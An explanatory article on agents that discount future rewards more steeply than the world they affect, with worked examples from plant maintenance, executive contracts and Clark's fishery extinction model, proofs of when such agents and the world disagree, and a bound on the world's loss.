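# When an Agent Discounts the Future More Steeply Than the World It Affects

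## What does it mean for an agent and the world to discount differently?

Discounting means giving a benefit or harm less weight the later it arrives. Economists discount when they compare investments, and computer scientists do so in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from reward signals. An agent, whether a person or a program, often acts on behalf of others and may discount differently than they do. If it discounts more steeply, it can favour acts that they would reject, even if everyone agrees on what each act will bring about and when.

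Suppose a plant manager skips this year's service on a machine, which raises the year's profit and, with it, the manager's bonus. Some years later the machine breaks down, at a cost well above the price of the service. By then the manager has moved to another company, and the owners, who expect to hold the plant for decades, bear the whole cost.

Executives say they would make choices of this kind. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, asked 401 financial executives what their company might do if, near the end of a quarter, it looked likely to miss an earnings target. About 80% agreed that it would cut discretionary spending, a single category that included research, advertising and maintenance. Some 55% agreed that it would delay a new project even at a small sacrifice in value. Only about a tenth of the people approached responded,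 and what they said they would do may differ from what they have done. Many also blamed the stock market's harsh reaction to a missed target. The survey is therefore decent evidence that managers trade later value for present results, but weak evidence that they do so because they care little about the future.

### Weights on future rewards

A reward stream is the sequence of benefits and costs that a course of action produces, with one number per period. Skipping the service produces a positive number in the first period, then zeros, then a large negative number. A discount function lists the weight a utility gives each period's reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) requires only that the weights be nonnegative and have a finite sum. A reward's present value is the reward multiplied by its weight, and the value of the stream is the sum of these present values.

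Under exponential discounting, the most common kind, the weight shrinks by the same proportion every period. That proportion is the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, and the stream r₀, r₁, r₂, … has the value

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

A discount factor γ near zero makes an agent short-sighted, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it, and a factor near one makes it value later rewards almost as much as present ones. Economists more often quote a discount rate, which is 1/γ − 1 expressed as a percentage, so a higher rate means more impatience.

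Small differences between discount factors compound over time. A reward of 1 due in 10 periods has a present value of 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349 at a factor of 0.9 and 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904 at a factor of 0.99. If the reward is due in 100 periods, the values are about 0.00003 and 0.366.

The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), summarizes this discounting in one number, the sum of all the weights 1 + γ + γ² + …. With a factor of 0.9 the horizon is 10, so an agent values a reward of 1 in every period forever as much as ten such rewards without discounting. With a factor of 0.99 the horizon is 100. Rewards beyond the horizon still count, and at a factor of 0.9 those from period 10 onwards carry 35% of the total weight. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* calls 1/(1 − γ) the "quasi-horizon" and uses "effective horizon" for the earlier point at which half of the total weight is used up.

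| Discount factor | Discount rate per period | Effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) | Periods until half the weight is used up | Present value of 1 due in 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11.1% | 10 | 7 | 0.349 |
| 0.99 | 1.0% | 100 | 69 | 0.904 |

A discount factor means little unless the length of a period is stated. *Evaluating AI Investment Strategies* (2026) gives an effective horizon of 100 trading days for an investor who rebalances daily with a factor of 0.99, and 20 weeks for one who rebalances weekly with a factor of 0.95. With five trading days in a week, these horizons are the same length, so the two investors are about equally patient, although comparing the factors alone would make the daily investor seem more patient.

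### Personal utility and world utility

The vocabulary for comparing an agent with the world comes from *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999), in which Wolpert and Tumer study how to set the goals of many separate learning programs so that the system as a whole does well. They define world utility as a function, imposed from outside the system, that ranks the system's whole histories by what the designer ultimately wants. They suggest that one could declare the world utility of a capitalist economy to be its average GDP over time, even if nobody in the economy is pursuing that. For the plant, world utility ranks its possible histories as the owners would. In other cases, a principal or a whole society takes the owners' place.

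Personal utility is the function an observer uses to score one agent's behaviour. It may differ from any goal written into the agent's program, which Wolpert and Tumer call private utility. This separation lets an observer assign the plant manager a personal utility with steeply falling weights if the manager's choices score well on it, without having to establish what the manager is really trying to do.

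An agent's personal utility is factored, or aligned, with respect to world utility when any change made by the agent alone raises personal utility if and only if it raises world utility. The formal definition compares only the signs of the two changes, not their sizes. The manager's personal utility is not factored, because skipping the service raises it but lowers the owners' utility.

Wolpert and Tumer do not require either utility to be a discounted sum, which they treat as a special case. They show that an exponential discounter ranks the futures that are still possible in the same order whether it adds up rewards from the beginning of time or restarts the sum each period.

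The simplest version of the mismatch uses that special case and adds a strong assumption, namely that both utilities sum the same rewards and differ only in the weights:

- personal utility = r₀ + γ_A r₁ + γ_A² r₂ + …
- world utility = r₀ + γ_W r₁ + γ_W² r₂ + …

Here we assume that the agent and the world value the same stream of rewards, but the agent's discount factor, γ_A, is smaller than the world's, γ_W. The machine's breakdown is then one negative reward in that stream, and the manager gives it less weight than the owners do, or none if the manager is certain to have left by then. Any disagreement between them must therefore come from timing. This assumption excludes many conflicts, such as a factory polluting a river today. The pollution harms the neighbours today, and no change in discount factors would make the factory's owner count that harm.

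Changing an agent's discount factor can change its choice even when the rewards stay the same. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a toy example in which one branch of a fork yields rewards of 0, 50 and −50 in successive periods. With a discount factor of γ, that branch is worth 50γ − 50γ² at the fork. This value is close to zero when γ is near 0, rises to 12.5 at γ = 0.5, and falls back towards zero as γ approaches 1. The agent therefore takes this branch at intermediate values of γ and the other branch at very low and very high ones.

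### Why an agent may give early periods more weight

The simplest reason for an agent to discount the future is pure impatience. It may prefer a benefit now to the same benefit later, and economists have usually interpreted discount factors this way for the last century. In a learning program, a programmer chooses the discount factor and may have no view about the future. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that a factor below one keeps the sum of an endless stream of bounded rewards finite and gives strong guarantees that some standard algorithms will converge.

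A perfectly patient agent can also discount because it may not be there later. Suppose the manager has a 10% chance of leaving in each period and gets nothing from the plant afterwards. The chance of still being in the job after k periods is 0.9ᵏ, so the manager values a reward due then at 0.9ᵏ of its size, as an impatient agent with a discount factor of 0.9 would. If the manager is also slightly impatient, with a factor of 0.99, the combined factor is 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891. This equivalence holds only if the risk of leaving is constant and does not depend on what the manager does, which is doubtful if the manager's neglect might be discovered early.

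With a fixed end date, the weights stay high through the last period and then drop to zero. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* treats this as the discount function of an agent that does not care what happens after a given step. If the agent has five years left, it counts a breakdown in year four in full but ignores one in year six.

Moqi Xu's 2011 working paper on 3,717 employment contracts of American chief executives bears on both causes. *How CEO Security Affects Investment Strategies*, a summary of the paper in strategy+business, reports that executives spent 20% more on capital projects in the first year of a five-year contract than in the last. Executives without a fixed term, whom the board could dismiss at any time, invested much less throughout. The causes are hard to separate in practice because a contract also protects an executive less as it runs out. In *The costs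 and benefits of long-term CEO contracts*, Xu reports that the probability of turnover rises by 20% with each year closer to expiry.

Other studies of departing executives suggest the opposite. *Does Executive Compensation Affect Investment?* started from the hypothesis that executives cut investment in their last years in office, but found that spending on research and advertising was highest in those years. Joo, Georgakakis and Sidhu, in *CEO career horizon and innovation*, describe a U-shaped relation between the time an executive has left and the firm's innovation, and their subtitle mentions "long-term legacy". This likely means that an end date removes an agent's interest in later periods only if the agent gets nothing from them. An executive who cares about a reputation, or who keeps shares in the firm, still gives some weight to what happens after leaving.

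Poor foresight is the least obvious cause, because the agent here may be perfectly patient and certain to stay. Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, model an agent who values all periods equally but sees distant ones less clearly. The agent starts with a prior belief about how good or bad events of a certain type usually are, with mean μ and variance σ_u². It then forms a noisy estimate of the particular event ahead. The estimate is right on average, but the variance of its noise grows in proportion to the distance t, as σ_ε²t. A rational agent trusts a noisy estimate less and leans more on the prior, so on average its belief about an event of true value u is

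μ + D(t)(u − μ), where D(t) = 1/(1 + αt) and α = σ_ε²/σ_u².

If the prior mean is zero, the average belief is D(t) times the true value, so D(t) behaves as a discount function. With α = 0.1, the agent responds to an event ten periods away as if it mattered half as much as it does.

Their example is a driver who sees a pothole in the distance. Swerving costs 2 and hitting the hole will cost 4, but most potholes are small, with an average cost of 1. From far off, the noise in the driver's estimate has nine times the variance of the prior, so D is 0.1. The driver therefore expects a cost of 1.3 on average, stays on course and hits the hole. The driver cared about the impact as much as anyone would, but underestimated it. A manager who has never seen this type of machine fail is in a similar position.

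Poor foresight resembles impatience only in part. D(t) is hyperbolic, falling quickly at first and slowly later. It is exponential only if the noise grows exponentially with distance, an assumption that Gabaix and Laibson call "heroic". Beliefs also shrink towards the prior mean, which need not be zero. If events of a type are usually worth 1 and this one is worth 0.5, the agent will overrate it when it is far off. Poor foresight therefore produces steep discounting only for events more extreme than the agent expects, though a ruinous breakdown would normally be one.

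### Why the cause matters for the remedy

The ranking of reward streams depends only on the weights. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 by taste and a fully patient agent with a constant 10% chance of leaving rank every stream identically, so each will skip the service in the same circumstances and cost the owners the same amount. An outside observer may be unable to tell why an agent discounts. Gabaix and Laibson prove that a researcher who fits a standard model of discounted choice to their agents' decisions will recover D(t), scaled to start at one, as a taste that the agents don't have.

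Each remedy acts on a different source of the discount weights. An engineer's report on the state of the machine would change the decision of a manager who had not foreseen the breakdown, but not that of a manager who knows about it and will be gone before it happens. In Gabaix and Laibson's model, as-if discounting disappears once the agent has full information. They cite an experiment by Liebman and Luttmer in which teaching older workers about the gains from delaying Social Security raised their labour supply by four percentage points in the following year.

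A longer stay is the more promising change for that manager. *CEO Contract Horizon and Innovation* estimates that an additional contract year leads to higher-quality innovation, and uses changes in the regulation of contract length to support a causal interpretation. But Xu points out that a long contract also makes an undisciplined executive harder to dismiss.

Neither information nor tenure helps if the manager simply prefers to be rewarded sooner. The owners could hold back part of the bonus until the machine has survived ten years, but the manager would discount the bonus too. At a yearly discount factor of 0.9, pay due in ten years is worth only 0.349 times as much to the manager as the same pay today. A penalty for skipping the service would have to be almost three times as large to have the same effect after ten years as it would immediately.

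## How can the agent gain while the world loses?

The simplest act that can divide an agent from the world brings a benefit b at once and a cost c after n periods. Skipping the machine's service is such an act if the manager and the owners both know that the breakdown will come, and when. The agent multiplies the later cost by γ_Aⁿ and the world multiplies it by γ_Wⁿ, so the act changes the two utilities by

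- personal utility: b − γ_Aⁿc
- world utility: b − γ_Wⁿc

The agent gains if b/c is above γ_Aⁿ, and the world loses if b/c is below γ_Wⁿ. Both happen when

γ_Aⁿ < b/c < γ_Wⁿ

Suppose skipping the service saves 1 now, the breakdown costs 2 ten periods later, and the discount factors are 0.9 for the agent and 0.99 for the world. The agent discounts the breakdown to 2 × 0.349 = 0.70, for a net gain of 0.30. At the world's discount factor, the breakdown counts as 2 × 0.904 = 1.81, for a net loss of 0.81. The ratio b/c is 0.5, between 0.349 and 0.904. If the breakdown cost only 1.05, skipping the service would be a net gain for both, and if it cost 3, it would be a net loss for both.

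Because γ_Aⁿ is smaller than γ_Wⁿ at every delay n, the agent accepts every delayed harm that would be acceptable under the world's discount factor, and some that would not be.

### How the delay changes the disagreement

The table below shows how the interval of disagreement depends on the delay, for the same two discount factors. The last column gives the interval as a range of costs for an act whose immediate benefit is 1.

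| Delay n | Lower end γ_Aⁿ | Upper end γ_Wⁿ | Width | Upper end ÷ lower end | Costs in dispute for a benefit of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.990 | 0.090 | 1.1 | 1.01 to 1.11 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.904 | 0.556 | 2.6 | 1.11 to 2.87 |
| 25 | 0.072 | 0.778 | 0.706 | 10.8 | 1.29 to 13.9 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.605 | 0.600 | 117 | 1.65 to 194 |

Each extra period takes 10% off the lower end and 1% off the upper end. At short delays the two ends are both close to 1, so the lower end falls much faster and the interval widens. By period 25 the lower end is down to 0.072 and has little left to lose. A tenth of 0.072 is less than a hundredth of 0.778, so from then on the upper end falls faster and the interval narrows. The exact peak is at

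n = ln(ln γ_A / ln γ_W) / ln(γ_W / γ_A) ≈ 24.7

With a more patient agent, whose factor is 0.95, the peak comes later, near period 40.

The interval shrinks after the peak because the world discounts too, and eventually gives the cost little weight. If the cost is always twice the benefit, both the agent and the world reject the act at delays of up to 6 periods. From 7 to 68 periods, only the agent accepts it. From 69 periods onwards, both do. At a delay of 500 periods, the upper end of the interval is below 0.007, and the world would accept a cost of 150 for a benefit of 1.

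The ratio of the two ends grows by a factor of 0.99/0.9 = 1.1 with each period of delay. At a delay of 50 periods, the agent will accept a cost of up to 194 for a benefit of 1, while the world will accept at most 1.65. The width would be the probability of a disagreement if b/c were uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, but there is no reason to expect that of real acts. For someone worried about rare and very large harms, the ratio is probably more useful than the width, since it shows how many times larger a cost the agent will accept than the world will.

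### The investment that the agent refuses

Reversing the signs gives an act with a cost now and a benefit later. If the cost is 1 today and the benefit is 2 in ten periods, the act is worth −0.30 to the agent and +0.81 to the world, so the agent refuses it. The thresholds are the same as before, but they apply to the ratio of cost to benefit instead of b/c.

A gain-first change is an act whose benefits all come before its costs, and a cost-first change is one whose costs all come before its benefits. The plant manager may face either one, depending on the starting plan. If the plan includes the service, skipping it is a gain-first change that the manager makes but the owners would reject. If the plan leaves the service out, adding it is a cost-first change that the manager refuses but the owners would want. The owners lose the same amount either way, but the second case looks like inaction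 and is easier to overlook.

### Selling the whole stock

Fisheries are a well-studied case where the loss is spread over all later years. Suppose the owner of a fish stock can catch and sell all of it now for 100, or take fish worth 5 every year forever, starting next year. An endless yearly payment is worth the payment divided by the discount rate, so the yearly catch is worth 50 at a rate of 10% and 500 at 1%. If the owner discounts at 10% and the world at 1%, the owner gains 50 by selling everything now, while the world loses 400. The owner does better by selling everything whenever their rate is above 5%, which is the value of the yearly catch as a share of the sale price.

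The mathematician Colin Clark analysed this choice in 1973, in *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species* and a companion article in *Science*. He showed that a rational sole owner could deliberately wipe out a fish stock, whereas economists mostly blamed overfishing on the absence of an owner. Clark was arguing against the view that a private owner would never fish a stock below the size that gives the largest sustainable catch, however high the owner's discount rate. A 1962 study of Pacific halibut by Crutchfield and Zellner had reached that conclusion, as Munro and Sumaila (2015) recount in *On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries Economics*.

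His model adds growth and harvesting costs to the simple choice between everything and 5 a year, and it lets the owner keep a stock of any size. In the version that Munro later developed with Clark, a stock of size x grows each year by

F(x) = gx(1 − x/K)

Here K is the size the stock would reach without fishing, and g is the growth rate of a very small stock, which has plenty of food and space. An owner who catches F(x) a year keeps the stock constant. The price of fish is fixed, but each fish costs more to catch as the stock shrinks. The owner chooses the catches that maximize the present value of future profits at a discount rate δ.

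To see what the owner will do, ignore the harvesting costs at first. Leaving one more fish in the sea gives up the profit on it today and raises every later year's sustainable catch by F′(x) = g(1 − 2x/K) fish. This is worth doing as long as F′(x) is greater than δ, so the best stock for the owner is

x* = (K/2)(1 − δ/g)

For a species with g = 5%, an owner with a discount rate of 1% would keep the stock at 40% of K. At 4% the owner would keep only 10% of K, and at 5% or more no positive stock satisfies the rule. Leaving fish in the sea also lowers harvesting costs, because a denser stock is cheaper to catch. The full rule adds this saving to F′(x) and sets the total equal to the discount rate δ, so the owner reduces the stock whenever its total return is below δ.

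Extinction then requires that the discount rate be high relative to the growth rate and that the last fish still sell for more than it costs to catch. Munro and Sumaila state the first condition as δ > g when costs do not depend on the size of the stock, and note that Clark's more rigorous condition is δ > 2g. The extra g accounts for the savings from keeping a larger stock, which makes fish cheaper to catch. If the cost of catching a fish rises faster and faster as the stock thins, but stays below the price, these savings can add at most another g to the yield from leaving fish in the sea. Extinction is therefore the most profitable plan at any discount rate above 2g, whatever the exact costs are, while between g and 2g the most profitable plan depends on those costs.

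The two discount factors used above fall on opposite sides of these limits. A yearly factor of 0.9 corresponds to a rate of about 11%, which is more than twice 5%. If catching even the last fish is profitable, an owner with this factor will fish as fast as possible until none are left. An owner with the world's factor of 0.99, or a rate of about 1%, would keep the stock at 40% of K or more.

Clark's real-world example was the blue whale. Struben, in *Decision rules and assumptions in overexploitation of renewable resources*, puts the whale's maximum growth rate in Clark's example at about 10% a year, so Clark's stricter condition would require a discount rate above 20%. Struben complains that later writers cited the result as plain truth, although it describes a highly rational owner in a long-run equilibrium. Real whalers misjudge the number of whales and need time to expand or scrap their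 fleets. The model is therefore better evidence that extinction can be profitable than that this calculation explains what happened to the whales.

### What later work qualified

The second condition, that catching the last fish must be profitable, matters a great deal. In *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction*, Sinn (1982) considered a species whose catch per fisherman falls towards zero as the stock vanishes. If a day's work costs as much as two fish sell for, fishing becomes unprofitable once a day's catch falls below two fish, and even an owner with no interest in the future leaves the rest alone. Sinn thought this plausible for fish scattered over the ocean, but less so for species that gather in dense schools, such as the Peruvian anchovy, because the catch may stay high until the stock is nearly gone.

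A later dispute concerned the same question. In 2007 Grafton and colleagues argued in *Science*, using data from real fisheries, that the most profitable stock is larger than the one that gives the largest sustainable catch, and that extinction is no threat even at high discount rates. Clark, Munro and Sumaila objected in 2010. Kompas, Hilborn and Grafton replied in *Limits to the Privatization of Fishery Resources* that one cannot presume that an owner would exterminate a stock, and that the best stock may stay large even if the discount rate is far above the growth rate.

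Much of the disagreement depends on two exponents. Suppose the catch is proportional to E^α x^β, where E is fishing effort and x is the stock. If β is small, thinning the stock hardly reduces the catch. If α is below 1, a very small fleet catches a lot per boat, so a little fishing can still be profitable when few fish are left. According to Munro and Sumaila, Clark proved that extinction is never the most profitable plan if α + β is greater than 1, whatever the discount rate. If the sum is 1 or less, extinction is the most profitable plan under some combination of prices, costs and discount rates. Sinn's scattered fish have α = 1 and β above zero, so the sum is greater than 1 and extinction is never the most profitable plan for them.

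For one of the fisheries in the 2007 article, Grafton's group estimated exponents that add up to exactly 1. Munro and Sumaila, who were parties to the dispute, say this supports Clark. But a sum even slightly above 1 would rule out extinction, so this one estimate is weak evidence of how often a real owner would want to fish a stock to extinction.

Clark's model also assumes that every fish brings the same profit however many the owner sells at once. Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, let the benefit of an extra fish shrink as the catch grows. A discount rate above the growth rate then leads to extinction only if the stock starts small. An earlier paper, *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, found that a large enough stock may survive even an infinite discount rate. This is probably because someone who cares only about today still has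 a limited use for fish today, and a large stock can replace what that person takes.

Cropper also considers species that die out once their numbers fall below some minimum. If the stock is only just above that minimum, it grows so slowly that any worthwhile catch lies far in the future. Fishing it out is the most profitable plan even at a low discount rate, as long as catching some of the animals is still profitable once the stock is below the minimum. A patient world could also choose extinction if it valued the animals only for the profit from catching them, so an extinction does not prove that the owner and the world disagreed.

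### When the discount rate is not to blame

A gap between private and social discount rates is only one reason an owner may overfish. In *Fishery Economics*, Morey (1980) shows that a sole owner will harvest as society would want if the owner's discount rate equals society's, the price of fish reflects its value to society, and the owner's costs equal society's costs. The last two conditions amount to assuming that the agent and the world sum the same rewards. Munro and Sumaila think it reasonable to suppose that society's discount rate is lower than the owner's, but they also point out that people value the mere existence of a species. Nobody pays a private owner for that value, so the owner has little reason to count it and would ignore it even with society's discount rate.

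Overfishing can look like the result of impatience when the cause is that nobody owns the fish. A fisherman who leaves a fish in an unowned fishery cannot expect to catch it later, because someone else will probably take it first. Morey explains that each fisherman behaves as if the discount rate were infinite, however much he cares about the future. New boats keep arriving until the profits are gone, and the stock settles where an owner with an infinite discount rate would have left it. Making the fishermen more patient would not save any fish, but giving one of them control of the stock might.

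## When do the two disagree, and how much can the world lose?

Whether an agent and the world can disagree, as they may about skipping a service or fishing out a stock, depends on the weights in their utilities. Call the agent's weights a₀, a₁, a₂, … and the world's w₀, w₁, w₂, …, and suppose for now that every reward stream is possible. The agent and the world then rank all streams alike if and only if their weights are proportional, meaning that some positive number k satisfies aₜ = k·wₜ in every period t.

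Proportional weights guarantee agreement because the agent's utility from any stream is then a positive constant k times the world's, so both rank all streams the same way. Suppose a manager receives 1% of the plant's profit every year and otherwise discounts as the owners do. The manager's weights are a hundredth of the owners', so the two agree about every stream. They would still agree if the manager's share were smaller, as long as it was the same every year.

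For the converse, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, construct a trade on which any two utilities with non-proportional weights disagree. Suppose first that all the weights are positive. There must then be two periods, s and a later t, for which aₜ/aₛ differs from wₜ/wₛ. The ratio aₜ/aₛ is the reward in period s that the agent values as much as a reward of 1 in period t, and wₜ/wₛ is the corresponding reward for the world. The trade is a choice between a reward of r in period s and a reward of 1 in period t, with r halfway between the two ratios. Whoever has the lower ratio takes r, and the other waits for the reward of 1.

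If the agent's discount factor is 0.9, the world's is 0.99, and the two rewards are one period apart, the earlier reward r is 0.945. The agent takes it because a reward of 1 in the next period is worth only 0.9 to the agent. The world would wait because it values the later reward at 0.99.

Weights of zero need a separate step. A manager who will leave after five years and gives no weight to year six is indifferent to whether a breakdown happens that year, but the owners are not, so their rankings differ. Lattimore and Hutter were comparing the weights that a single agent uses at different ages, where proportionality determines whether the agent keeps to its own plans, but their proof also applies to two parties.

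Two exponential discounters agree on every trade only if the weights they give each period are proportional. Both give period 0 a weight of 1, so their weights, and therefore their discount factors, must be equal. Any difference in the factors makes them disagree on some trade, though it may be a very close one. If the agent's factor is 0.9899 and the world's is 0.99, the largest cost in period 50 that the agent will accept for a benefit in period 0 is only about 0.5% more than the world would accept.

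All this assumes that the world's utility is a weighted sum. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example that no fixed discount factor can fit. A walker follows a cliff forever on a low path worth 100, a middle path worth 0 or a high path worth 50, and may jump down a level but never climb back. Pitis also assigns utilities to several routes that include jumps. Whatever the fixed discount factor, choosing rewards for the three paths to fit the high path and the routes with jumps makes the low path worse than the middle one. An agent with a fixed factor therefore cannot rank every route by the world's utility. It may still choose well, since Pitis proves that some process with a fixed factor gives the best policy its true utility.

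### The errors run one way

Real choices rarely include every possible stream. If an agent whose discount factor γ_A is below the world's factor γ_W faces only gain-first changes, it approves every change the world approves, and usually some others. If it faces only cost-first changes, the world approves every change the agent approves.

To prove this, let Δₜ be the amount by which a gain-first change alters the reward in period t, and let m be the last period with a benefit. Write W for the resulting change in world utility and A for the change in personal utility. With ρ = γ_A/γ_W, which is less than 1,

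- W = Δ₀ + γ_W Δ₁ + γ_W² Δ₂ + …
- A = Δ₀ + ρ γ_W Δ₁ + ρ² γ_W² Δ₂ + …

Each term of A is the matching term of W multiplied by ρᵗ, so later terms shrink more. Compare this with multiplying every term by the same number, ρᵐ. The benefits come no later than period m, so they shrink by no more than that. The costs come after period m, so they shrink by more. Both differences work in the agent's favour, which gives

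A ≥ ρᵐ W

If W is positive, A must be positive too. If we reverse all the signs, the change becomes cost-first, m becomes the last period with a cost, and the inequality becomes A ≤ ρᵐ W. So a cost-first change with a positive A must have a positive W.

For example, an act might bring a gain of 3 now and 2 in the next period, then a loss of 1 in each of the following four periods. With the usual discount factors, the world gains 1.12. Here m = 1 and ρ = 0.909, so the agent must gain at least 1.02, and it gains 2.01.

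If the plant's manager is less patient than its owners but counts the same rewards, the owners can accept any investment the manager proposes and reject any loan-like scheme the manager turns down. They need to check only the investments the manager rejected and the loan-like schemes the manager wants to accept.

The result extends to menus with many options, as long as any two of them differ by a gain-first change. Suppose the manager can postpone the service by any number of years, and each further year saves money early and costs more later. Apart from ties, the manager will postpone the service at least as long as the world would. If the world's favourite were a longer delay than the manager's, switching to it would be a gain-first change that the world approves. The manager would approve it too, so the shorter delay could not have been the manager's clear favourite.

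The proof also works without exponential discounting, as long as the ratio aₜ/wₜ never rises as t grows. This condition holds, for example, for a manager who discounts as the owners do until a fixed leaving date and ignores everything afterwards, because the ratio is 1 until that date and 0 from then on.

An agent with poor foresight can be more patient than the world about trades far in the future. In Gabaix and Laibson's model, an agent whose prior belief has a mean of zero behaves on average as if it weighted a payoff t periods away by 1/(1 + αt). With α = 0.1 and a world factor of 0.99, the ratio of the agent's weight to the world's falls until about period 89 and then rises, because a hyperbola eventually falls more slowly than an exponential. An agent choosing today would therefore rather have 1 in period 250 than 0.7 in period 200, while the world would prefer the 0.7.

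### Changes with more than one switch

Many projects are neither gain-first nor cost-first. A mine, for example, costs money to open, earns profits for a while and then leaves a bill for cleaning up. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, have a numerical example of this kind. One option pays 1 immediately, and the other pays 0, 6 and −8 in successive periods. Switching from the first option to the second changes the rewards by −1, +6 and −8, which is worth

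−1 + 6γ − 8γ²

This is positive only when γ lies between 1/4 and 1/2. Very impatient people dislike the initial cost, and patient ones dislike the clean-up.

The agent can now wrongly accept a project or wrongly refuse one. The project here is worthwhile at a discount factor of 0.4, but not at 0.2 or 0.9. If the world's factor is 0.9, an agent with a factor of 0.4 wrongly accepts it. If the world's factor is 0.4, an agent with a factor of 0.2 wrongly refuses it. Making the agent more patient can even create a disagreement. When the world's factor is 0.9, an agent at 0.2 rightly refuses the project, but raising the agent's factor to 0.4 makes it accept.

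Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that there is no general limit to the number of such reversals. For any even number of discount factors between 0 and 1, they construct a choice between two options whose ranking switches at exactly those factors. The reward streams this requires are rather contrived, because by Descartes' rule of signs the rewards must change sign at least as many times as the ranking switches. A gain-first or cost-first change has only one change of sign, so it can have only one break-even factor. Making the agent more patient therefore can never cause it to start disagreeing with a more patient world.

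### Choices that cannot divide them

The agent and the world agree on some choices however far apart their discount factors are. If one option gives a higher reward than another in every period, any positive weights favour it. If the weights fall over time, they also favour an option whose running total is never behind and sometimes ahead. For example, an interest-free loan of 1 adds 1 now and subtracts 1 later, so the borrower's running total is never negative. The loan is a gain-first change, but it leaves even a patient world no worse off.

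The two also cannot disagree if all rewards arrive at one fixed date. If that date is period 10, the agent multiplies every reward by 0.9¹⁰ and the world multiplies it by 0.99¹⁰, so both prefer the larger reward. They can disagree once the choice affects the date. Suppose a careful project yields a reward of 1 in period 10 and a hurried version yields 0.7 in period 5. Waiting the extra five periods multiplies a reward's value by 0.59 for the agent and by 0.95 for the world, so the agent prefers the hurried version and the world prefers the careful one.

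The two also make the same choices if both are patient enough, at least in a finite decision process. Such a process has finitely many states and actions, and each action brings a reward and leads to a next state with fixed probabilities. A policy assigns one action to each state. Blackwell proved in 1962 that every such process has a policy that is optimal for all discount factors sufficiently close to 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the lowest factor above which the set of optimal policies stays the same.

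Once the discount factor γ is close enough to 1, the best policy no longer changes. The proof compares policies in pairs. For a given starting state, the value of a policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values is also such a ratio, so unless it is zero everywhere, it is zero at only finitely many values of γ. Since there are finitely many pairs of policies and finitely many states, there is a highest such value below 1, and above it the order of the policies stays the same.

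If γ_A and γ_W both lie above the Blackwell factor, the agent's optimal policy is also optimal for the world, and the world loses nothing. Suppose the only decision is whether to skip a service, which saves 1 now and costs 2 in ten periods. The break-even factor solves γ¹⁰ = 1/2 and is about 0.933, so an agent with a factor of 0.9 skips the service. If the world's factor is 0.99, raising the agent's factor to 0.95 removes the world's whole loss, because the agent no longer skips the service.

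The definition of the Blackwell factor requires the whole set of optimal policies to stop changing, because an agent might choose any policy in that set. In Grand-Clément and Petrik's example, a third option gives successive rewards of 0, 8/3 and −16/9. Its value is exactly 1 at a factor of 3/4 and below 1 at every other factor. Taking the immediate reward of 1 is optimal from γ = 1/2 upwards, but the Blackwell factor is 3/4, because an agent with exactly that factor might choose the third option instead. At a world factor of 0.9, that option is worth 0.96, so the world would lose 0.04.

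### How close to 1 the Blackwell factor can be

No discount factor below 1 is high enough to guarantee, for every finite process, that more patience wouldn't change the agent's choice. The longer the consequences take to arrive, the higher the factor has to be. If the breakdown still causes a loss of 2 but comes after 100 periods, the break-even factor rises from 0.933 to 0.993, and after 1,000 periods it is 0.9993.

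Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues prove a more general link between patience and the speed of events in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015). They slow a process by adding a fixed chance that the state stays the same in each period. If that chance is 10/11, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 ranks all policies in the slowed process exactly as an agent with a factor of 0.9 does in the original. An agent that is patient enough for a fast-moving problem can therefore be short-sighted in a slow one with the same discount factor.

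Grand-Clément and Petrik derive a strict upper bound on the Blackwell factor for any given process with rational rewards and probabilities. The bound depends on the number of states, the size of the rewards and the common denominator of the rewards and probabilities. For a process with two states, in which all probabilities and rewards are multiples of 0.1 and no reward is larger than 1, the bound is about 1 − 4 × 10⁻²³. An agent with that discount factor would have an effective horizon of more than 10²² periods. The Blackwell factor is probably far lower in most cases, and Grand-Clément and Petrik expect that others can tighten the bound, but the current one offers little practical reassurance.

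The restriction to finite processes matters too. In Clark's fishery, the owner can keep a stock of any size. For the species with a 5% growth rate, and without harvesting costs, the best stock is 40% of the unfished stock at a discount rate of 1%, 45% at 0.5% and 49% at 0.1%. It keeps rising as the rate falls to zero, so even a very patient owner doesn't agree exactly with a slightly more patient world, though the disagreement becomes small.

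### A limit on the loss

How much the world loses from a disagreement depends on how much reward a period can bring. Suppose every reward lies between 0 and some maximum R_max. The agent follows the plan that is best by its own weights, and the loss is the amount by which this plan falls short of the best possible world utility. It can be no larger than

(γ_W − γ_A) R_max / ((1 − γ_W)(1 − γ_A))

Petrik and Scherrer, in *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*, derived this expression, and Jiang and colleagues give a shorter derivation. The expression is simpler than it looks, because it equals

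R_max × (1/(1 − γ_W) − 1/(1 − γ_A))

which is the largest reward multiplied by the difference between the two effective horizons.

The derivation starts with a single stream. The world's weight on period t exceeds the agent's by γ_Wᵗ − γ_Aᵗ. Multiplying this difference by the period's reward and summing over all periods gives the amount by which the world values the stream more than the agent does. Because every reward is between 0 and R_max, this amount is between 0 and the expression above, which we call G.

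Now let P be the plan that is best for the world and Q the plan that the agent chooses.

1. The world's value of P is at most the agent's value of P plus G.
2. The agent's value of P is at most the agent's value of Q, because the agent chose Q.
3. The agent's value of Q is at most the world's value of Q.

Together these imply that the world's value of P is at most its value of Q plus G, so the world loses at most G.

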